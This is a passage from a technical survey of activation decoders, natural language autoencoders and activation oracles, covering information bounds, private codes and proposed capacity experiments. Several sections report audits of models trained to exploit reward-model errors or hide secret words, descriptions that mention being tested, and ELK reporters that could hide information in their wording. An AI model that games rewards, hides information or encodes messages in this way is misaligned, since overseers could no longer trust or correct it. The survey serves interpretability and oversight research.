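where $H$ is now differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous quantities. Here the text is the evidence and the activation is what the model has to predict. Lek and colleagues trace the bound to a 2003 paper by David Barber and Felix Agakov. They also show that the usual reward for a natural language autoencoder is, up to scale and a constant, a log-likelihood of this kind. The density behind it is a single cluster around the predicted direction, so the bound is loose when a description fits several distinct groups of activations.

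Nobody knows $H(R)$ for a real model's activations, so the bound cannot give a number of bits. It can still rank decoders, because $H(R)$ is the same for all of them. The bound can also rise because the reconstructor has improved while the descriptions have not. Lek and colleagues controlled for this in one of their decoders by scoring early and later descriptions with the same frozen reconstructor. The later descriptions scored 0.466 and the early ones 0.332, so the descriptions had become more informative to that reconstructor.

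FVE does not convert into bits either, except under strong assumptions. If an activation were a single number with a Gaussian distribution, and the reconstructor's errors were Gaussian too, the bound would be

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{FVE}}$$

or one bit at an FVE of 0.75. With 4,096 independent numbers of equal variance, the same FVE would require 4,096 bits. But 150 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 can hold at most 2,550 bits. Some published decoders do reach about 0.75 with descriptions of at most 150 tokens, so their activations cannot be distributed like this. A few directions may account for much of the variance, and describing those roughly would take far fewer bits. A detail that affects only a thousandth of the variance would hardly change FVE, even if it were the fact that an auditor needed.

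### Matched, missing and mismatched descriptions

To measure what a reader learns from a description, Lek and colleagues compare the reader's log loss under three conditions. The reader sees the description of the right activation, no description, or a *hard negative*, which is the description of a very similar text with a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words but give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" A description that mentions only the loan of a book would not help with this question.

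The *matched gain* is the loss without a description minus the loss with the right one. The *mismatch penalty* is the loss with the hard negative minus the loss without a description. Their sum is the separation:

$$L_{\text{hard}}-L_{\text{matched}}=\left(L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{matched}}\right)+\left(L_{\text{hard}}-L_{\text{none}}\right)$$

To see how the two parts behave, suppose a reader without a description gives each of two answers a probability of one half. The right description raises the probability it gives the right answer, and the hard negative raises the probability it gives the wrong answer by the same amount.

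| Reader's confidence (invented numbers) | Matched gain (nats) | Mismatch penalty (nats) | Separation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 2.20 |

The gain cannot exceed 0.69 nats (one bit), but the penalty has no upper limit. A large separation therefore depends mostly on how confidently wrong the reader is when given the wrong description, as with the shuffled activations discussed earlier.

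Lek and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders on three open models and tested them on 658 pairs of texts. The next table gives ranges across the three models.

| Nats | After the warm start | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Matched gain | 0.19–0.29 | 0.31–0.49 |
| Mismatch penalty | 0.44–0.83 | 0.91–1.86 |
| Separation | about 0.6–1.1 | 1.2–2.4 |

The primary measure is the separation, but the matched gain is easier to interpret as information. Both texts in each pair are counted, so the two answers are equally common, and the reader was at chance without a description. The gain is therefore a lower bound on the information that descriptions carry about the answer. It rose from 0.27–0.42 bits to 0.45–0.71 bits, out of a maximum of one bit.

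The same training made the descriptions less reliable. As judged by a separate language model, the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support grew by up to 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente's group had found a steady rate on Claude models, but the two studies used different target models, judges and warm-start texts, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. In descriptions from the four decoders that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Still, a reader who saw only these descriptions picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

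These percentages cover only claims about the source text. The judge skipped claims about the target model's hidden computation because they cannot be checked against the source text.

### A distinction that reconstruction does not reward

Lek and colleagues also show that a description can carry information without earning any reward. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point right, up, left or down:

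$$(1,0),\quad(0,1),\quad(-1,0),\quad(0,-1)$$

A description that only reveals that the direction is horizontal rules out two of the four and so carries exactly one bit. The reconstructor has to predict a vector of length one, and the lowest average squared error it can reach is

$$2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations that fit the description. Without a description, the mean of all four directions is zero and the error is 2. With the description, right and left still average to zero. If the reconstructor guesses right, its squared error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, which is 2 again. The description has earned nothing.

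A different description could reveal that the direction is either right or up. This is also one bit, but the mean of the two directions is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a length of 0.71, so the error falls to 0.59. The reward therefore depends on both how many possibilities the description rules out and where the remaining ones lie.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. In one example, the true activation points right, at $(1, 0)$, but the noisy copy is proportional to $(0.55, 0.5)$, which is almost as close to up as to right. Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise, $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the estimate to $(0.91, 0)$ and reduces the error to 0.01.

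Flow-NLA sums the errors over a range of noise levels. With ideal reconstructors, half the area between the error curves with and without the description equals the information gained across that range. In the four-direction example, this is about one bit, which is correct. The table compares the two rewards late in training. The behavior score measures how well a reader predicts whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

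| Target model | Reward | Source questions right (%) | Behavior score | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
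| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's rate of false or unsupported claims was 9 to 17 points lower at about the same usefulness, but most of its claims still lacked support. The theory doesn't explain the improvement, because neither reward compares claims with the source text. Lek and colleagues caution that the training runs also differed in other ways, which limits how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

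### Informative text that is false

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much reconstruction depends on the generated text being true. Researchers trained one natural language autoencoder in the ordinary way and warm-started another on false statements they had asked Claude to write about each passage. They then trained both with the same reinforcement learning.

| Warm-start texts | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start (%) | True claims at the end (%) |
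|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The second decoder's claims were 99.3 percent false, yet reconstruction from them was almost as good. One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the passage's last word correctly even when it invented everything else, and that word matters a great deal for reconstructing the activation at that position. In another run, a decoder that wrote only about the end of the passage reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, as with the decoder that always swaps "noun" and "verb".

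In another version, Claude's texts all ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. A sentence that is the same in every description takes up space and carries no information about the activation. Training for reconstruction therefore removes constant text, whether true or false, but does not directly penalize a false claim that varies with the activation.

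These were small experiments on one older model, and larger decoders may be more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 24 percent of claims about details.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested which claims reconstruction depends on by changing one specific claim at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen decoder and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims made a clear difference. The true share is probably higher, because even a topic that the activation was known to contain passed a similar test only 28 percent of the time. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when he masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject more than on any one detail.

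Dingeto then built small artificial settings in which he knew exactly what every activation contained. In all five standard training runs, the decoder and reconstructor developed *private codes*, false wording that the reconstructor needed. For example, a decoder might write "mirror" for texts without a mirror, and the reconstructor might learn what the word stands for. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the decoder's output. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims kept their effect.

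The activation and text are the same in both tests, so their mutual information is too. Only the family of readers differs, and one reader can use the codes while another cannot. Paraphrasing might miss such a code, because a paraphrase of a false claim about a mirror still mentions a mirror. The paraphrase test on descriptions from Claude's decoders therefore makes codes in the exact wording unlikely but does not rule out codes in the claims.

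Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the decoder. His method, RECAP, trains the target model so that simple linear probes can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial settings, new decoders then stated those facts correctly and the codes disappeared. On a small pretrained model, Pythia-160M, decoders stated them correctly only 44 to 46 percent of the time. An independent probe could help find the false claims, since it scored a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP. The method requires researchers to choose the facts in advance, so it would not help with unexpected ones.

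Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that a description explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that links an activation to words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the reconstruction would be just as good with the second part removed, or replaced by a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

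A reader test has the same problem when its questions are only about the source text. A description can let a reader answer all of them without revealing anything about how the target model uses the activation. Testing a claim about that use requires an answer $Y$ that depends on it, such as what the model does after researchers change the activation or the prompt.

### Evidence from interventions and audits

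Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several tests of this kind. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The decoder's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two predicted vectors to the real activation. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time.

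This result is evidence against a private code, at least for these words. If "rabbit" had been an arbitrary signal for something else, replacing it with "mouse" probably would not have produced a line about a mouse. The result is weaker evidence about planning, because adding a vector for "mouse" might make the word more likely whatever role the activation had played.

A second experiment avoids that objection. The researchers told Opus in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. This made Opus give odd numbers much more often, though the edit mentioned no particular answer. A random vector had less effect. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers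 could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but argue that it might represent the instructions or a tendency toward some output rather than a belief. They make a similar objection to the finding that descriptions mention being tested more often during evaluations than in ordinary use. The mentions also became rarer with more realistic prompts, but an activation that only registers artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

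Audits provide more practical evidence. When an early version of Opus answered English prompts in Russian, descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left untranslated. In another audit, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in the model that scores its answers. Agents given descriptions from a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of the behavior without access to the training data, while agents given a sparse autoencoder, an older interpretability tool, did not do so reliably.

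The second audit does not establish how much information was in the activations, because the decoder started as a copy of the model under investigation. Its weights already contained traces of the fictional research paper from which that model had learned about these errors. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the knowledge belongs to that model either way. But measuring what the activations contain would require a decoder without that knowledge.

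In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, training each copy to hide one word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then described the copies' activations with decoders already released for the original models. At token positions where the text was identical for all three copies of a model, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. Neither text inversion nor the decoder's knowledge can explain the difference.

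As a simplified example, suppose that each such description names the right word with probability 0.20, each of two wrong words with probability 0.02, and otherwise no word. The choice among the three words has an entropy of 1.58 bits. A description that names a word reduces this to 0.82 bits, but only 24 percent of descriptions name one, so the average reduction is 0.18 bits per description. An auditor can combine evidence from many positions, but the total reduction will be smaller than the sum of the separate ones because neighboring activations are related.

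### Recovering the input text before answering

A decoder that answers questions directly both reads the activation and chooses an answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps. Its decoder reconstructs the source text from the last token's activation without being given a question, and a separate frozen model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone.

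This test uses a reader to measure how much of the input the generated text preserves. It cannot show whether the activation adds anything to that input, because the method trains the decoder for text inversion. However, researchers can inspect the reconstruction to see whether a wrong answer came from the decoder or the reader.

The decoder was first trained on the source texts. A second stage used pairs of its own reconstructions to train it to favor those that preserved the main point, the details, and the names and numbers. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this second stage raised the average score for main points and details from 0.389 to 0.624. The best decoder that answered questions directly scored 0.492. The model that graded the answers had also supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain may come from the decoder learning what that model scores highly. The share of outputs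 in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats also rose, from 1.5 to 36.6 percent.

Zhao and colleagues used a different grader for two new kinds of text: harmful requests and one-sentence summaries of clinical notes. They also tested a reader given no text and one given the original text, which provides a floor and a ceiling for each score.

| Measure | No text | Direct answers | Answers from the reconstruction | Original text |
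|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a harmful request | 0.07 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Patient's name correct | 0.00 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Patient's name invented | 0.00 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Patient's sex correct | 0.70 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The reconstructions preserved the intent of a request better but almost never contained the right name. Their advantage was that they usually omitted the name, while the other decoders nearly always invented one. The format may explain some of this difference, because a decoder asked for a patient's name is prompted to supply one, whereas a reader can see that a reconstruction contains none. An invented name would also increase a reader's log loss if the reader trusted it.

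The last row shows that, before the second training stage, answers from the reconstructions gave the patient's sex correctly 96 percent of the time. Afterward, they were no more accurate than the answers of a reader given no text, although the direct decoders' results show that this information was still in Llama's activations.

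## Whether a decoder with billions of parameters should be strong or constrained

Hewitt and Liang worried that even a small neural network could learn a task by itself, while Pimentel's group wanted the most accurate probe available. A large decoder strengthens both arguments, because it has many more ways to be right without reading the answer from the activations and it can also give answers that no classifier could.

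### What a powerful decoder makes possible

Some questions have no list of possible answers. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the target model an encoded instruction to follow without revealing it, then asked the oracle for the instruction's exact wording. In another, they fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same unrelated prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between the two models' activations. The oracle identified finance as the subject of the fine-tuning. With a classifier, the researchers would have had to guess the subject in advance.

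A small decoder may also fail to use information that a larger one can. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) has the most direct evidence for this. Its decoder comes from a different model family than the target model, so a trained adapter converts each activation into vectors that the decoder can process. The paper compared four Qwen3 decoders with the same target, Llama 3.1 8B. F1 measures how many words the generated and reference answers share, and BERTScore measures their similarity in meaning.

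| Decoder parameters | Loss (bits per token) | F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.77 | 0.250 | 0.323 |
| 4 billion | 2.36 | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| 8 billion | 2.26 | 0.294 | 0.368 |
| 14 billion | 2.17 | 0.309 | 0.388 |

Loss fell by 0.6 bits per token from the smallest decoder to the largest. Some of this improvement might have occurred without any activations. The paper tested a decoder without them, but not at every size, so we can't tell how much of the 0.6 bits comes from reading the activations better.

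### How broader training changed activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues started with 64,000 training examples from *LatentQA*, then added 336,000 yes-or-no classification questions, and finally 600,000 examples of predicting nearby text. Their four main tests were finding a word the target model hints at, finding the user gender it has learned to assume, recovering the encoded instruction, and identifying what fine-tuning changed.

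They compared the training sets on the first three tests, PersonaQA and new classification questions. The full training set gave the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error in the other two. On the hidden-word test, the full oracle found the word 21 percent of the time when it received activations from the whole prompt, and an oracle trained only on *LatentQA* found it 4.4 percent of the time. On the encoded instruction, the full oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The *LatentQA* oracle was already about as good as the earlier methods on all three secret-keeping tests.

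The fourth test has no such comparison. The full oracle averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as an existing method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the method identified the subject of the fine-tuning, and higher scores require noticing that something is wrong with the model. Only one of the six fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate, so higher scores may not have been possible for the others.

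Each step added more examples and new kinds of examples. To separate the effects of quantity and variety, Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each, one on only *LatentQA* and classification questions and the other on those plus text prediction. The more varied set did better on most measures, even though 60 percent of it was text prediction, which had no questions about personas or topics. Training on the full million examples did better still. They ran this comparison only on Qwen3-8B.

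*Universal Activation Verbalizer* shows how much a decoder's performance depends on the kinds of questions it was trained on. A decoder trained on classification and summaries had a loss of 3.59 bits per token on questions about facts. Adding such questions to the training data reduced the loss to 2.37 bits per token, although the activations were the same.

These results are a good argument for broad training but provide little evidence about size, because every oracle for a given model had the same number of parameters. The *LatentQA* oracle also improved without broader training. When it received one well-chosen activation instead of the activations from the whole prompt, its score on the hidden word rose from 4.4 to 21.6 percent, slightly above the full oracle's score with the whole prompt.

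### Inferring, recomputing and inventing

The PersonaQA experiments showed that a decoder can infer a plausible country from a name. The encoded instruction raises another problem. It is written in base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, which anyone can reverse. Karvonen and colleagues consider the secret impossible to recover from the prompt alone, but an oracle built on a model with 70 billion parameters could in principle recover the encoded string from the activations and decode it itself. A correct answer would then not show that the target model had decoded the instruction.

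Decoders also invent answers, and unlike a linear probe's errors, these can include detailed and convincing explanations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

For questions with a short list of answers, the decoder's extra power may bring no benefit. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on several narrow tasks, and the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. When a linear probe does equally well, it is the better choice because it has fewer other ways to arrive at the answer. This argument doesn't apply to open-ended questions, which a linear probe can't answer.

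### A reporter that predicts what people would believe

The most general argument for constraint predates activation decoders. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI system that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine on screen when it is not. The prediction model may represent the tampering internally, and the problem is to train a second model, the reporter, to output that information.

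The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the example of a diamond in a guarded room. People label the training examples and can judge only cases they understand, so two very different reporters fit the labels perfectly. The *direct translator* converts the prediction model's knowledge into answers. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. If a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

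An activation decoder can become a simulator in much the same way. Its reference texts often come from an annotator, a language model that has read the target model's input or written reasoning. A decoder that recovers that input or reasoning from the activations, then predicts what the annotator would write about it, can have as low a loss as one that translates the target model's knowledge. Neither log loss on the reference texts nor V-information can distinguish the two. Online codelength is shorter for whichever approach the decoder learns faster, which may be simulation.

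Penalizing a reporter's complexity helps only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. The translator has to connect the target model's concepts with human ones, which could be difficult if the two sets of concepts have little in common. The simulator needs only a model of how people interpret evidence. The Alignment Research Center repeatedly considers cases where the simulator is both simpler and faster. In these cases, penalizing the reporter's description length or running time would select the wrong reporter.

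Other proposals limit what the reporter can see or reward it for being informative:

- *Penalize the reporter for using many activations.* A few activations may be enough to determine what a person would believe, while the truth depends on many more. Giving the reporter a small fixed set doesn't solve this, because the prediction model may store the same kind of fact in different places each time.
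- *Compress the activations before the reporter sees them.* The smallest summary that answers the training questions may be a summary of what a person would believe, since it can leave out everything that person would not understand.
- *Reward answers that help another model predict the activations.* The reporter can hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check.

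The third proposal is close to how natural language autoencoders work, and Dingeto's private codes are a small-scale instance of the counterexample to it. The second counterexample is less certain because computing such a summary might be infeasible, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that compression makes it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

These are worst-case arguments, and the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that such situations may or may not come up in practice. The hidden-word tests are evidence that today's oracles do more than simulate an annotator, because an annotator who saw only the prompt would not know the word. But an oracle could translate the activations when a word is easy to read from them, and simulate an annotator when the question is about something subtler, such as the target model's intentions.

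### Six meanings of "simple"

A simple decoder could be one with few parameters, few trained parameters, little training data, little computation, narrow access to activations, or little outside knowledge. A decoder can have some of these properties without the others. The table compares four decoders on the properties that are easiest to count. The parameter counts for the logistic regression and the oracle's LoRA are calculated from their published settings.

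| Decoder | All parameters | Trained parameters | Training examples | Activations per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on one PersonaQA attribute | 41,000 | 41,000 | 160 | 1 |
| Patching into Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation oracle on Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 175 million | 1 million | 1 or more |
| Qwen3-4B with an adapter | 4 billion | 374 million | 1.4 million | 1 |

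Patching is the simplest method when measured by trained parameters and training data, but its decoder has about 200,000 times as many parameters as the logistic regression. The decoder with an adapter from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is half the size of the oracle but has more than twice as many trained parameters.

Even the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to what a decoder can do, because their location matters. In the same paper, a version with 483 million adapter parameters and a rank-16 LoRA had a loss of 2.42 bits per token. A version with 241 million adapter parameters and a rank-64 LoRA had 28 percent fewer trained parameters in total but a lower loss of 2.36 bits per token.

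A decoder can do more or less computation with the same parameters. If it has to answer immediately, it may be unable to decode a base64 string that it might decode after writing a thousand tokens of reasoning. In that case, limiting its output length would constrain it more than halving its size.

Bauer and colleagues found that their oracles invented fewer details when given activations from more positions, and that the relationship was roughly linear. A single activation makes it harder to reconstruct the whole input, but it also leaves more gaps for the decoder to fill with guesses. Karvonen and colleagues compromised by providing only one activation in two thirds of their classification examples, because an oracle with access to the whole sequence could solve many of these tasks by text inversion.

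A decoder with random initial weights would have no outside knowledge, so it could not guess Alice's country from her name unless it learned the connection in training. But it would also have to learn English from the reference texts, which would require far more training data.

Researchers need to decide which kind of error they want to prevent before they choose a constraint. Reducing the LoRA rank, for example, does not remove the knowledge in the frozen weights, which is where an invented country would come from.

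### A bottleneck between the activations and the decoder

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, keep a powerful decoder but restrict what reaches it. A linear encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 that score highest:

$$a'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}a+b)$$

Instead of the activation $a$, the decoder receives $a'$, a vector built from those 16 concepts. The encoder isn't given the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

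Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on web text split into stretches of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, received two consecutive stretches. The encoder processed the model's activations from the second, and the decoder predicted the third. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as marital status. They mainly compared this system with a *LatentQA* decoder that had the same training but received the activations directly.

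| Test | Result with the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about the user's age and gender | About equal to *LatentQA* after 36 million tokens of web text, worse with less |
| Harmful request presented as a dream | Identified in 50 percent of cases; every other method was below 30 percent |
| Harmful request split across a word game | Removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the score |
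| Secret hint containing the answer to a math problem | Best without the bottleneck, with *LatentQA* close behind |
| Concept added directly to the activations | Named far more often than by *LatentQA* |

The last test is the most informative for our purposes. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to the target model's activations. The input text was only "Hi.", so text inversion could not reveal the concept. The prompts in the tests with harmful requests and secret hints did contain the relevant words, so a decoder could do well just by recovering them.

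Training with the bottleneck also seems to improve the decoder. When Huang and colleagues removed the bottleneck at test time, the decoder had the same architecture and kind of input as *LatentQA*, but it was still better on average than *LatentQA* at identifying harmful requests. They suggest that this training made the decoder pick up finer details.

The bottleneck only loosely limits information. A choice of 16 concepts out of 32,768 can encode about 196 bits per activation, even without counting how strongly each concept is active. At 17 bits per token, that is enough for 11 tokens of text, so the bottleneck doesn't rule out text inversion. If anything stops the encoder from copying the text, it is the encoder's linear form and its training.

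Its main advantage is that researchers can inspect what the decoder received. When the target model refused harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half of the time, although the model usually cited the user's safety. A concept related to legal contexts and responsibility was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. This only weakly supports the decoder's answer, because the automatic description of that concept also mentions full stops, and we would need to know how often the concept is active in ordinary conversations. A second case is more convincing. The target model often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of such comparisons. Concepts related to dates were active in over 90 percent of them. Earlier research had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is independent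 evidence that dates contribute to it.

### Explainers that share the target model's weights

Another approach is to choose a decoder that needs little adaptation because it began as a copy of the target model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compared such copies with other models as explainers of Llama 3.1 8B. The explainers learned to describe directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in the target's activations. Each direction tends to be active for a particular kind of text. The researchers then tested the explainers on new directions, on complete activations and on differences between two activations.

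The first score in the table is a language model's rating of how well a description matches the reference. The other two are correlations, multiplied by 100, that measure how well a separate model can use the description to predict where the direction is active.

| Explainer | New directions | Complete activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
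| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The model with 70 billion parameters did worse than the smaller target model itself, and on complete activations it did worse than an untrained copy. Its size did not make up for its unfamiliarity with the target's activations. These have a different number of dimensions from its own, so it needed a projection to convert them. Pretraining that projection to match the two models' activations nearly tripled its score on complete activations.

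The decoder does not need the same weights as the target either, since Llama 3 8B, the previous version, did just as well as the target. The researchers suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* supports this with a decoder from a different model family. With a much larger adapter, pretrained on 469,000 texts, a four-billion-parameter Qwen decoder achieved a BERTScore of 0.369 on Llama's activations, compared with 0.379 for Llama's own decoder. An outside decoder may therefore do nearly as well as the target's own once it has learned to convert the activations.

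Sharing weights also reduces the training needed. With 0.8 percent of the training data, Llama reached 71 percent of its final rating on new directions, while Qwen reached only 35 percent of its final rating, which was lower than Llama's. The two explainers are about equally simple in size and computation, but Qwen needs much more data.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* calls the target's advantage over other explainers "privileged access". This differs from privileged information, which depends on what activations add to the input text. One of the paper's experiments shows the difference. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, and explainers had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83 percent of the time and a trained Llama 58 percent. The explainers received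 the question as text and had no activations to read, so the copy could do better just by working out how it would answer the question itself.

A copy of the target model therefore suits an auditor who wants accurate answers from little training data, but it can recompute so much of what the target model computed that it is a poor choice for measuring what the activations contain. The sparse autoencoder directions largely avoid this problem because the explainer receives no text to recompute from.

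### A proposed capacity sweep

No published study seems to have varied a decoder's capacity while also measuring what it can do without activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes closest, with four decoder sizes. Huang and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and found no clear trend, but they measured how interpretable the encoder's concepts were rather than how well the decoder read them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* leaves the effect of explainer capacity to future work. The design proposed below combines measures from earlier sections.

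The target model and its activations stay fixed. The decoders range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and come from one family with a shared tokenizer, so that their losses are comparable. Researchers fine-tune each size with several LoRA ranks, such as 4, 16 and 64, and once with all weights trainable. For each combination of size and fine-tuning method, they train four versions of the decoder: with shuffled activations, with real activations, with the target model's input text alone (the input-only baseline), and with both the text and real activations.

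The invented numbers below, in bits per reference text, show why all four are necessary.

| Decoder | Shuffled activations | Real activations | Input text | Text and real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 34 | 30 | 29 |
| Large, first scenario | 36 | 24 | 27 | 20 |
| Large, second scenario | 36 | 24 | 21 | 20 |

In both scenarios, the loss with real activations is 24 bits for the large decoder and 34 for the small one, and the activations save 12 bits and 6 bits respectively. A study without the two text columns would therefore reach the same conclusion in both scenarios. In the first scenario, adding activations to the text saves the small decoder 1 bit and the large one 7. The large decoder can use information in the activations that it could not get from the text, which favors the argument for strength. In the second scenario, the saving is 1 bit at both sizes. The large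 decoder's advantage comes mainly from answering better from the text, which favors constraint if the goal is to measure privileged information.

Codelength also reflects how much training data a decoder needs. Suppose that a rank-4 LoRA has a codelength of 3,000 bits on the first hundred texts and full fine-tuning has a codelength of 3,600, but that afterward the LoRA's loss is 24 bits per text and full fine-tuning's is 22. Full fine-tuning then needs another 300 texts to make up the 600-bit difference. The LoRA therefore has the shorter code for datasets of between 100 and 400 texts, and full fine-tuning does for larger ones. If the large decoders have shorter codes from the start, there is no such tradeoff.

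The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of decoders. If the reference texts only describe what an annotator could see in the input, a human simulator will do well at every size. The sweep should therefore include hidden words or other facts that an annotator could not infer from the text, and an input-only baseline with no information about which copy of the target model is being probed. It should also test each trained decoder on activations from a copy that never learned the fact. If larger decoders name the fact more often for the copy that learned it but not for the other, they are reading the activations better. If they give equally specific answers for both, they are inventing more.

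With four sizes, four training settings and four kinds of input, the design requires 64 training runs for each random seed. Bauer and colleagues warn that changing the LoRA rank can destabilize training, so researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each combination. Otherwise, a high-rank decoder might have a high loss only because its training failed, and constrained decoders would wrongly look better.
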